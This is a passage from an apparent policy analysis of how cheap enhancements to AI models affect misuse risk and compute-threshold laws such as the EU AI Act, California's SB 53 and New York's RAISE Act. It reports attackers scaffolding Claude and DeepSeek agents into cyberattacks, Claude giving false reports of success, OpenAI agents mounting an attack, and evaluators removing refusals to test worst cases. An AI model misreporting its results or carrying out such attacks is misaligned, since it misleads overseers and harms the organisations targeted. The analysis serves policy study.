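The trial is only indirect evidence about cheap enhancements. Participants used leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, but without fine-tuning or special scaffolding. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not a worst-case estimate and do not cover added tools. But open models have since matched many of the systems in the trial, so its results are a reasonable first guess at what a novice would gain from a 2026 open model that lacked refusals but had no other enhancements.

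These results are a poor guide to what a trained biologist would gain, because an expert knows which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer. A group that shared its skills might also do better than people working alone. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

### What attackers have used

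In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had placed Claude inside a scaffold and directed it at about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions, and that a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output also included some false reports of success. The attackers built their own enhancement around a leading model they had rented, without needing its weights or any fine-tuning.

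Other groups prefer open-weight models. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says hackers like DeepSeek's models because they are fairly capable, cheap to run, easy to customise and less likely to refuse. Western models are "highly sought-after" but take more effort to misuse. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

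TeamT5 also reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase. If it did, the groups gained from AI even if they could have carried out each attack without it.

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks uncovered a case that shows how much an attack's success can still depend on human skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an attacker who instructed an agent running mainly on DeepSeek. The agent chose targets and tried published attacks on them by itself. In minutes it did targeting work that the researchers thought would take a person hundreds of hours, but none of its attacks succeeded. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand and broke into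 three.

Some attackers divide a single operation between a person and an AI agent. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a ransomware attack carried out this way, the first that his company, Bitdefender, had investigated.

Some attackers rent closed models, some use open ones, and some do both. TeamT5 found one group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a business selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack. An attacker who uses DeepSeek may be renting it, since DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing the weights. The scaffold is the best-documented enhancement in these cases. There is much less public evidence that attackers gain from fine-tuning models themselves.

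But that evidence is lopsided. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and report it, as Anthropic did. Nobody receives a record when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers. Researchers learned of the DeepSeek operation only because its agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the attacker's files. Skilled groups that fine-tune their own models and make fewer mistakes could be missing from this evidence.

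### Cyberattacks and biology

Enhancement helps more with cyberattacks than with biology, partly because computers can check whether an attack worked. An agent that breaks into a test system gets the clear, quick signal that reinforcement learning needs. A laboratory experiment may take days, can fail for reasons nobody notices, and costs money each time. OpenAI had to train its biology model mostly on questions about laboratory work, which are an imperfect substitute for the work itself.

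An AI agent can also carry out much of a cyberattack without human help, while in biology a person usually has to do the physical work. The novice trial suggests this physical work is a real barrier, though it may weaken as people become better at using AI or connect it to laboratory equipment. For now, premise 6 is well supported for experienced hackers who want to work faster, but the evidence that cheap enhancements let novices cause severe biological harm is weak.

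The severity of the possible harm still matters, as well as its likelihood. If one in a thousand attempted biological attacks would otherwise succeed, multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds only four successes per 10,000 attempts. A government could reasonably worry more about those four than about a far larger number of website break-ins. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true starting chance or whether the trial's estimate would apply to a real attack.

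Defenders can also respond faster to cyberattacks. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days and send the fix to users everywhere, although many install it late. The DeepSeek agent looked for servers running an old version of a program, with flaws that newer releases had already fixed. Defenders can use the same open models as attackers. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

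AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A few months can be enough for defenders to find and fix many software flaws using the best closed models, before attackers get open models of similar ability. Developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

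## Laws that count training compute

Governments can use that warning time only if they know what developers have built. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some developers to tell them, and all three decide which developers to cover partly by the size of the training run. The second conclusion of the argument from cheap enhancements is that such laws do not cover models that followers improve after training. This is true of most of these models, but the developer of the base model sometimes still has duties. In one unusual case, a follower can acquire duties without doing any training.

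### Why lawmakers chose compute

A safety law should identify risky models before they reach the public. Training compute is suitable for this because developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that expects to pass the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, even if training has not begun.

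The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also note that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in a single number. Developers can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, as in the calculation for the $14 reasoning model, or from the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

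Benchmark scores would measure capability more directly, but they are not available until a model has been trained, and they can vary by several points from one run to the next. A high compute threshold also spares small developers the paperwork. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million.

Training compute tracks capability only roughly, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4, yet it scored higher than o1, which OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4.

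### What each law counts

The table includes two earlier American measures that are no longer in play, because they dealt with enhancements differently.

| Law | Main threshold | Rule for enhanced models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million | Also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
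| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Also covered a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million | Since amended |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Counts fine-tuning and some synthetic data; separate rule for outsiders who modify a model | In force |

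SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts later training, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one large run into a smaller run and a long fine-tuning stage. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that developer has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and adds 10²⁰ operations of training does not become a frontier developer.

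New York's distillation clause, as originally written, would have covered few followers. Its $5 million threshold was thousands of times the $1,150 estimated earlier for fine-tuning a student with 32 billion weights. The bill also imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The distillation clause is best treated as part of the 2025 bill, not current law, unless the consolidated text includes it.

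The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones and works differently. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider, usually the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

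This second set of duties applies to models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the tools the model can use and its number of business users.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the timetable for these models did not change.

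### The $14 reasoning model under EU law

The AI Act does not state when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, but the Commission's guidelines do. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change is significant. The usual sign of a significant change is that it took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a company sold the $14 reasoning model in the EU. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so the limit is:

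3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the limit. Counting the compute used to generate the data would not change the outcome. If Gemini had 100 billion active weights, a figure chosen only for illustration, and generated 10,000 tokens for each of the 59,029 questions, it would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/10,000 of the limit. To reach the limit, the company would have to spend about $1.6 million on chips.

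A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a lower threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The $14 model also falls below this threshold, by a factor of more than 3,000.

The Commission made the limit relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Oddly, this makes the limit for a very large base model higher than the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. Llama 3.1-405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so an outsider could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ without reaching a third of that. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

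These guidelines do not bind the courts, and they describe the one-third test as "indicative". The European Commission could in principle argue that a smaller modification had changed a model's capabilities enough to make the modifier a provider. This seems unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and specifically above the one-third threshold.

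### Larger enhancements and other methods

The table applies the one-third test to other enhancements, as if an outsider had carried them out on someone else's model.

| Enhancement | Share of the base model's training compute | Share of the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| $14 reasoning model | 0.0003% | 0.0009% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs, one pass | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Turning V3's base model into R1 | 5.5%, measured in chip-hours | 17% |
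| Post-training at the 10% level DeepSeek reported for V3.2 | 10% | 30% |
| Scaffold around a rented model | 0 | 0 |
| More test-time compute | 0 | 0 |

Even the work that produced R1, one of the most influential enhancements yet, falls well short of the one-third threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking". If post-training keeps growing relative to pretraining, the rule will cover well-funded modifiers long before it covers small labs.

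For distillation, the result depends on the Commission not counting the compute that trained the teacher. If the student's developer had to count the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, the second example would be far above the limit. But so would every small student of a large teacher, including a narrow model that sorts customer emails. A follower who used a closed teacher would also have to guess how much compute the teacher's developer had used.

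The compute for generating training examples does count towards the 10²⁵ threshold if the examples are not public, including examples that the developer throws away. This adds surprisingly little. Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns against Claude was 400 billion tokens. If the teacher used 100 billion weights for each token, an assumed figure, then generating them took:

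2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than 1% of the threshold. Even this amount would not count if the examples were published, because the Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data.

A scaffold changes no weights, so its builder has not modified the model. The builder may be the provider of an AI system, and so have separate duties that depend on what the system is for. However, if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission considers the company the model's provider. A small firm could therefore take on the duties of a large model's provider without using any training compute.

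Extra test-time compute does not count toward the training total, no matter how much someone buys. But if a model's owner trains it on its own answers, that training counts. The distinction therefore depends on whether the answers are used to change a model, even though a computer produces them the same way in either case.

### A trailing lab's own training run

Thresholds work better on followers that pretrain their own models. DeepSeek-V4's largest version took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, just below the EU threshold. If post-training added another 10%, as it did for V3.2, the total would be:

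9.7 × 10²⁴ × 1.1 ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The enhancement would move the model over the EU's compute threshold, because the EU counts a developer's own post-training. The total is so close to the threshold that the permitted error of 30% could put it on either side. SB 53 would not cover the same model, which would have about a ninth of the compute needed to reach that law's threshold.

If V4 is above the EU threshold, DeepSeek has the duties of a provider even though it is a Chinese company and publishes the weights. Uploading a model for download in the EU can count as putting it on the market, and the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. DeepSeek could still try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to prove, with evidence such as benchmark results, that V4 is not among the most advanced models. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind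 the frontier would help its case.

The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as most advanced to rise over time, which creates a problem largely unrelated to FLOP. A model eight months behind the most advanced ones may have every ability that alarmed governments eight months earlier, but its provider could argue that it no longer belongs in the strictest category. If a danger starts at a fixed level of capability, as practical help with a weapon does, legal requirements may loosen just as more actors reach that level.

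### What the base model's provider still has to do

When a follower modifies a model without becoming its provider, the original provider's duties continue, but how useful they are depends on the base model. Qwen2.5-32B is a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold, so Alibaba has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It has until August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the rules took effect. If the model's licence meets the EU's conditions for open-source models, Alibaba is exempt from most of the other requirements. None of these duties requires Alibaba to check whether someone could make the model dangerous.

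This gap is serious because many of the cheap enhancements described earlier began with Qwen models of about this size or smaller. Unless the Commission designates such a model, the systemic-risk rules don't require anyone to assess its dangerous capabilities before or after a follower enhances it.

The law covers cheap enhancements better when the base model is above the threshold, because its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission gives duties to those who make large modifications because, it argues, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes affect risk. This implies that the provider should consider the smaller changes it can foresee, including cheap fine-tuning, although the Commission does not say so directly in its guidelines. A provider could run a test like OpenAI's, which tried to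 build a dangerous version of gpt-oss before releasing the original model.

The timing matters most for open-weight models. Their developers cannot take back downloaded copies, so the assessment has to anticipate future enhancements.

SB 1047 addressed modified models more explicitly than current American law does. It would have required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions modified by others caused severe harm. SB 53 requires developers to disclose more about their models but imposes no comparable duty for modified versions.

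Most malicious actors would fall outside the AI Act's rules for providers however low the compute threshold was set, because a person becomes a provider by supplying a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who enhances a downloaded model at home and uses it for a crime has not done this, although other laws already prohibit the crime itself.

### Which criticisms defeat thresholds

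Davidson and colleagues were right that rules aimed at large training runs would miss most enhanced models. They proposed keeping oversight of training and extending governance to enhancements and deployment. Newsom made a broader objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

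A threshold fails on both criticisms if lawmakers use it to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Lowering it would not solve the problem. To cover the $14 model, the threshold would have to be below 10¹⁹ FLOP, which anyone can reach with a few hours on rented chips. A regulator would then receive notices about huge numbers of harmless projects and would probably learn little from them. The European Commission set a high threshold for modifiers so that most people could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

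In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and should not use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. The criticisms about enhancements do not rule out this use, because a filter can miss many models and still be useful if it catches the ones where new dangers usually appear.

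Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of large developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They reason that capabilities such as exploiting software flaws or designing biological weapons probably require a high level of performance, so the developers that spend most on compute should encounter them first. How much this oversight helps depends on whether governments use that time to prepare, for example by having the leading developers share information and build defensive tools.

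The lag that AISI measured on cyberattacks fits this account. A specialised biology model could be an exception, since it might need much less compute than a general one. Executive Order 14110 addressed this with its lower limit for models trained on biological sequences, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a similar limit.

Sara Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, so a threshold written into law soon becomes outdated. As developers spend more on compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also let later developers reach the same capability with less compute. If training became, for example, three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and a model trained with that amount would no longer trigger the EU's presumption.

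European governments have worried more about covering too many models. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

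A higher threshold would ease the pressure on regulators but would still miss developers who match earlier models with less compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU would no longer presume systemic risk for DeepSeek-V4 or even for Llama 3.1-405B. Hooker's criticism therefore applies strongly to a fixed threshold, but much less to one that regulators review regularly and combine with capability tests. The AI Act allows both. The Commission can change the threshold by itself and add benchmarks as further criteria, so the delay is due more to the Commission not using these powers than to a flaw in counting compute.

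The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that training compute will indicate less about what a model can do if developers make progress by using more compute on each answer. He distinguished between test-time compute used to serve customers and test-time compute used inside a lab to improve the next model. The EU's rules largely cover the internal use, because they count private synthetic data and the training that uses it. *Beyond Training* found that no existing regime attaches duties to test-time compute used to serve customers.

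DeepSeek's Speciale, a version of V3.2, came close to Gemini 3.0 Pro by writing very long answers, yet Epoch AI estimates that V3.2's training compute was less than half the EU threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can test it with as much test-time compute as a determined user could afford, but the systemic-risk rules do not require such a test for a model below it, such as Speciale, unless the Commission intervenes. Ord's objection therefore weakens the case for using training compute even as a first filter, and will weaken it further if more of the difference between models comes from how long they run.

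But Ord also noted that a model that needs a lot of compute for each answer is less useful to someone who has only the weights. Large-scale use would need a data centre or a hosting company, and governments can find either more easily than a downloaded file.

Pistillo and Villalobos focused on fixing compute thresholds. They examined four ways to gain capability without a correspondingly large training run: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of test-time compute. The EU has partly closed the first three loopholes for companies that train and sell their own models by requiring them to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for training any existing weights they build on. Regulators could also start counting the compute used to generate public synthetic data when the company that publishes the data also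 trains on it.

The one-third rule is harder to fix. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company would normally not become a provider. The first company did not do the extra training, and its own total is still below the threshold. The Commission could close this gap by also applying the one-third test's duties to any modification that brings the combined total above 10²⁵. That would cover a well-funded modifier but would still leave out almost every enhancement that a small lab or an individual can afford.

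## Policies that do not depend on training compute

### Duties on companies instead of models

Governments can regulate the companies that build advanced AI instead of deciding which models are risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a law covering any developer that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on research and development for general-purpose AI. The law would apply to all the company's risky activities, including work on models far below any compute threshold. For example, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold in California's SB 1047, but a spending test would have covered OpenAI.

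Such a law also avoids the question of when an enhancement creates a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and sooner if it makes a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. This would apply whether the increase came from fine-tuning, a scaffold or more test-time compute. The law could also cover how well a company guards unpublished training methods, which would slow the spread of techniques to followers.

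A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few large developers.

They raise a more serious objection themselves. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, rules for the largest companies will not be enough, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Strict limits on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. The argument from cheap enhancements implies that models well behind the frontier will become dangerous. The Allen Institute's coding agent cost $9,000, less than 1/100,000 of the suggested spending limit.

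Recent state laws add a revenue test to their training compute test, which can only reduce the number of companies they cover. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the revenue threshold at $500 million, and that Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 says the revenue test is meant to spare small startups, and a later one records that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

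A Michigan bill comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as covering any organisation that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for V3 would meet the $5 million condition, but the Allen Institute's $2.75 million for Olmo 3 would not.

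Regulating the right companies also achieves little if their duties are weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

### Testing for what a model could become

Davidson and colleagues take cheap enhancement as a given, and advise testing models with the best available enhancements and leaving a margin for future ones. An evaluator following this advice would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on the dangerous skill, and give it good tools and many attempts. In the $36 hacking experiment, testing the original agent with one attempt per puzzle would have missed more than a quarter of the puzzles within its reach.

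The margin covers techniques that nobody has invented or tried yet. Suppose a developer plans to add stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of simulated attacks, and its new model completes 35% with the best current enhancements. If a year of new techniques raised a similar model's score by 20 points, the developer should expect the new model to reach about 55% within a year and should add the safeguards now.

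The margin for a closed model only has to last until the next test, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model later. An open-weight model needs a margin that lasts as long as people might use it, which could be years.

This kind of testing is expensive. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning methods and specialist staff to build its worst-case versions of gpt-oss, and few small labs could do the same before publishing a fine-tuned model. A government institute could test some models for them, but not the thousands of variants that people upload.

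The main weakness is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for a single technique differed more than 300-fold between two sets of mathematics problems. A margin based on the higher estimate would hold back many harmless models, while a margin based on the lower estimate might miss a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if legal duties begin only when a developer discovers a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for it. Requiring outside testing would reduce that problem.

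### The decision to release weights

Whether a developer releases a model's weights affects whether followers can get a model good enough to build on. A developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently gives up these options by publishing the weights. For the most advanced models, Pilz and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a developer lets responsible researchers study the weights but does not publish them. A developer could also offer a model as a service for several months, learn how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

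Withholding weights has drawbacks, because people can use open models in ways they cannot use closed ones. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business that builds a product on an open model knows that the developer cannot change or withdraw it.

Researchers also need access to model weights. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier could not have been run through a developer's service, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research.

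Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Such differences can decide whether a product is viable for a small company.

Defenders also benefit. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI's agents. An organisation with a secret or isolated network may be unable to use any model that runs on someone else's computers.

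These benefits are a strong argument against restricting open models in general, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a model that has shown a dangerous new ability when tested with enhancements, since most hospitals, startups and researchers can manage with a slightly older model. Developers may also be able to publish some models more safely by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, although nobody has shown how well that works for models near the frontier.

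If a model is ahead of everything already published, releasing its weights would immediately give followers an ability that they would otherwise have to wait for. But withholding them may achieve little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. The largest open-weight models come mainly from China, so an American restriction would not stop their release.

### Limits on who can use the strongest models

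Developers can also restrict the use of closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since extended Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Such restrictions make it harder for malicious actors to build a scaffold around the best available model, as the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 did with Claude, and they prevent distillers from using the strongest model as a teacher.

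Restricting access to a chosen group disadvantages everyone outside it. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may need such a model as much as a large security company does. Restricted access also hinders independent researchers. Johan Land could not have built his puzzle-solving system without three companies' best public models.

If governments decide who gets access, they should explain how they decide. ARI (2026) claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group, but if its description is accurate, developers cannot know in advance what they have to show, and outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions are sound.

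Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out much of the world's AI computing power, should check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. This could stop a criminal who rents chips to run an open model, but not one who runs a smaller model at home. Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic described a reseller network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those the company banned.

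### Measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum about the distillation of American models by organisations based mainly in China. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the administration to telling American developers who was distilling their models and how, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices for detection and defence. The administration also promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, without naming any.

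The memorandum holds that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the memorandum warned of products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

Companies detect distillation by looking for patterns across many requests. One request for help with data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar ones from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. A distiller can spread its requests across several companies and mix them with other customers' traffic, so companies would detect more by comparing what they see. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies. Just Security reports that such sharing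 was still limited in April because companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed competitors to share. It recommends official guidance like a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

The US government has also threatened to punish Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Axios reported. American companies need a licence to supply controlled technology to organisations on the Entity List.

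The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the labs responsible for model theft and the resellers that helped them, and would create a public list of offenders. The president could then block their property, but would not have to. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because the president could offer not to block a lab's property if the lab stopped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The bill still had to pass both chambers.

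### Legitimate and covert distillation

Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum and accused Moonshot, objects only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" meant to steal American technology. Axios interprets this to mean that small-scale or authorised distillation is acceptable, but industrial-scale distillation is theft if it uses fraudulent accounts, evades access controls or violates a company's terms.

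The technique is the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on scale, permission and concealment. That is a sensible basis for punishment, but it leaves some cases unclear. For example, a university team might break a company's terms by training a small model on answers from the company's closed model, but do so openly and on a small scale.

A definition based on the technique alone would be worse. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, counted any supervised training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs as distillation if the two then had similar capabilities, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It did not distinguish between a company copying a competitor's model and one shrinking its own. The legislature has since repealed and replaced that text, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education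 (RAISE) Act* shows.

Even well-aimed measures can hamper ordinary research. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers often exploited them. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and says this should not worsen the service for legitimate customers. But a researcher who studies how models reason may need the outputs that are most useful to a distiller.

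Sanctions could also harm American companies. Just Security notes that blocking a Chinese lab would raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on its open models, and would burden the cloud companies that host them. In the statement translated by CSET, China's Ministry of Commerce said nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry has an interest in emphasising such opposition.

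These measures could slow a well-funded lab that needs large amounts of data from a closed model, but they would do much less to slow small labs. Just Security describes an analysis of how capabilities taken by a few Chinese labs spread to others through open-weight releases and published techniques. Once an open model has a capability, anyone can distil it from that model.

### Does distillation need advanced chips?

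Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on chips, because distilling a model at scale requires advanced chips and the controls therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training. IAPS agrees and criticises the memorandum for omitting chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The calculation used earlier for fine-tuning gives a rough check. Suppose a lab collected 400 billion tokens from Claude, Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, and used them to train a model that activates 49 billion weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V4's largest version does. One pass would take:

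6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 82,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, or three and a half days on 1,000 chips. It would cost about $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic's computers would already have generated the answers. Export controls are therefore unlikely to stop a lab that can pretrain a large model from taking this step.

The claim is more plausible for the whole process of building a competitive model. Pretraining V4 took about 80 times as much compute as this fine-tuning would. Reinforcement learning would take about eight times as much as the fine-tuning if it used 10% of pretraining compute, the level DeepSeek reported for V3.2. A shortage of chips therefore limits how strong a base model the lab can train and how much it can improve that model after the model has learned from the teacher.

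To test the claim, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same examples from a teacher model, then give each copy a different amount of compute for reinforcement learning. If the copies with little compute ended up nearly as capable as the others, chip controls would do little to limit what a lab gains from distillation. If they fell far behind, Anthropic's argument would be much stronger. The experiment would have to be large, since the earlier results on reinforcement learning suggest that results from small runs can be misleading.

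Labs' internal records could also help, by showing how many chip-hours each stage took and how much it improved the model. Public information is not enough to measure distillation's contribution. IAPS describes reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and thinks the company probably used distillation too. If both are true, outsiders cannot tell from V4's performance alone how much each contributed. Just Security expects that the assessments required by the bill would clarify how much distillation helps particular labs.

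### Preparing before followers catch up

Governments can also accept that followers will eventually gain a capability, and prepare for it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period. They want leading developers to tell governments what they find, and governments to fund defences that companies would not build on their own. Developers could then defend against attackers who have weaker models by using stronger models and running more copies of them.

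By most estimates, defenders against cyberattacks have four to eight months before an equally capable open model arrives. Many security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a flaw were found on the first day of the lag and fixed 90 days later, users would have about one month to install the fix with a four-month lag, or about five months with an eight-month lag.

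The number of flaws matters too. As an illustration, if a frontier model found 1,000 flaws at once and programmers could repair 100 a month, 600 would remain after four months and 200 after eight. Finding flaws faster does not help unless people can repair them faster. Defenders also have less time for repairs if they have to wait for access to the model, and more if they get it before the public does.

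A lag of this length is probably enough to repair the most serious flaws in well-maintained software that updates automatically, but it is not enough for hospital equipment or industrial machinery that owners rarely update and sometimes cannot. Those systems need protection that works even when a flaw remains, such as separation from the internet. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

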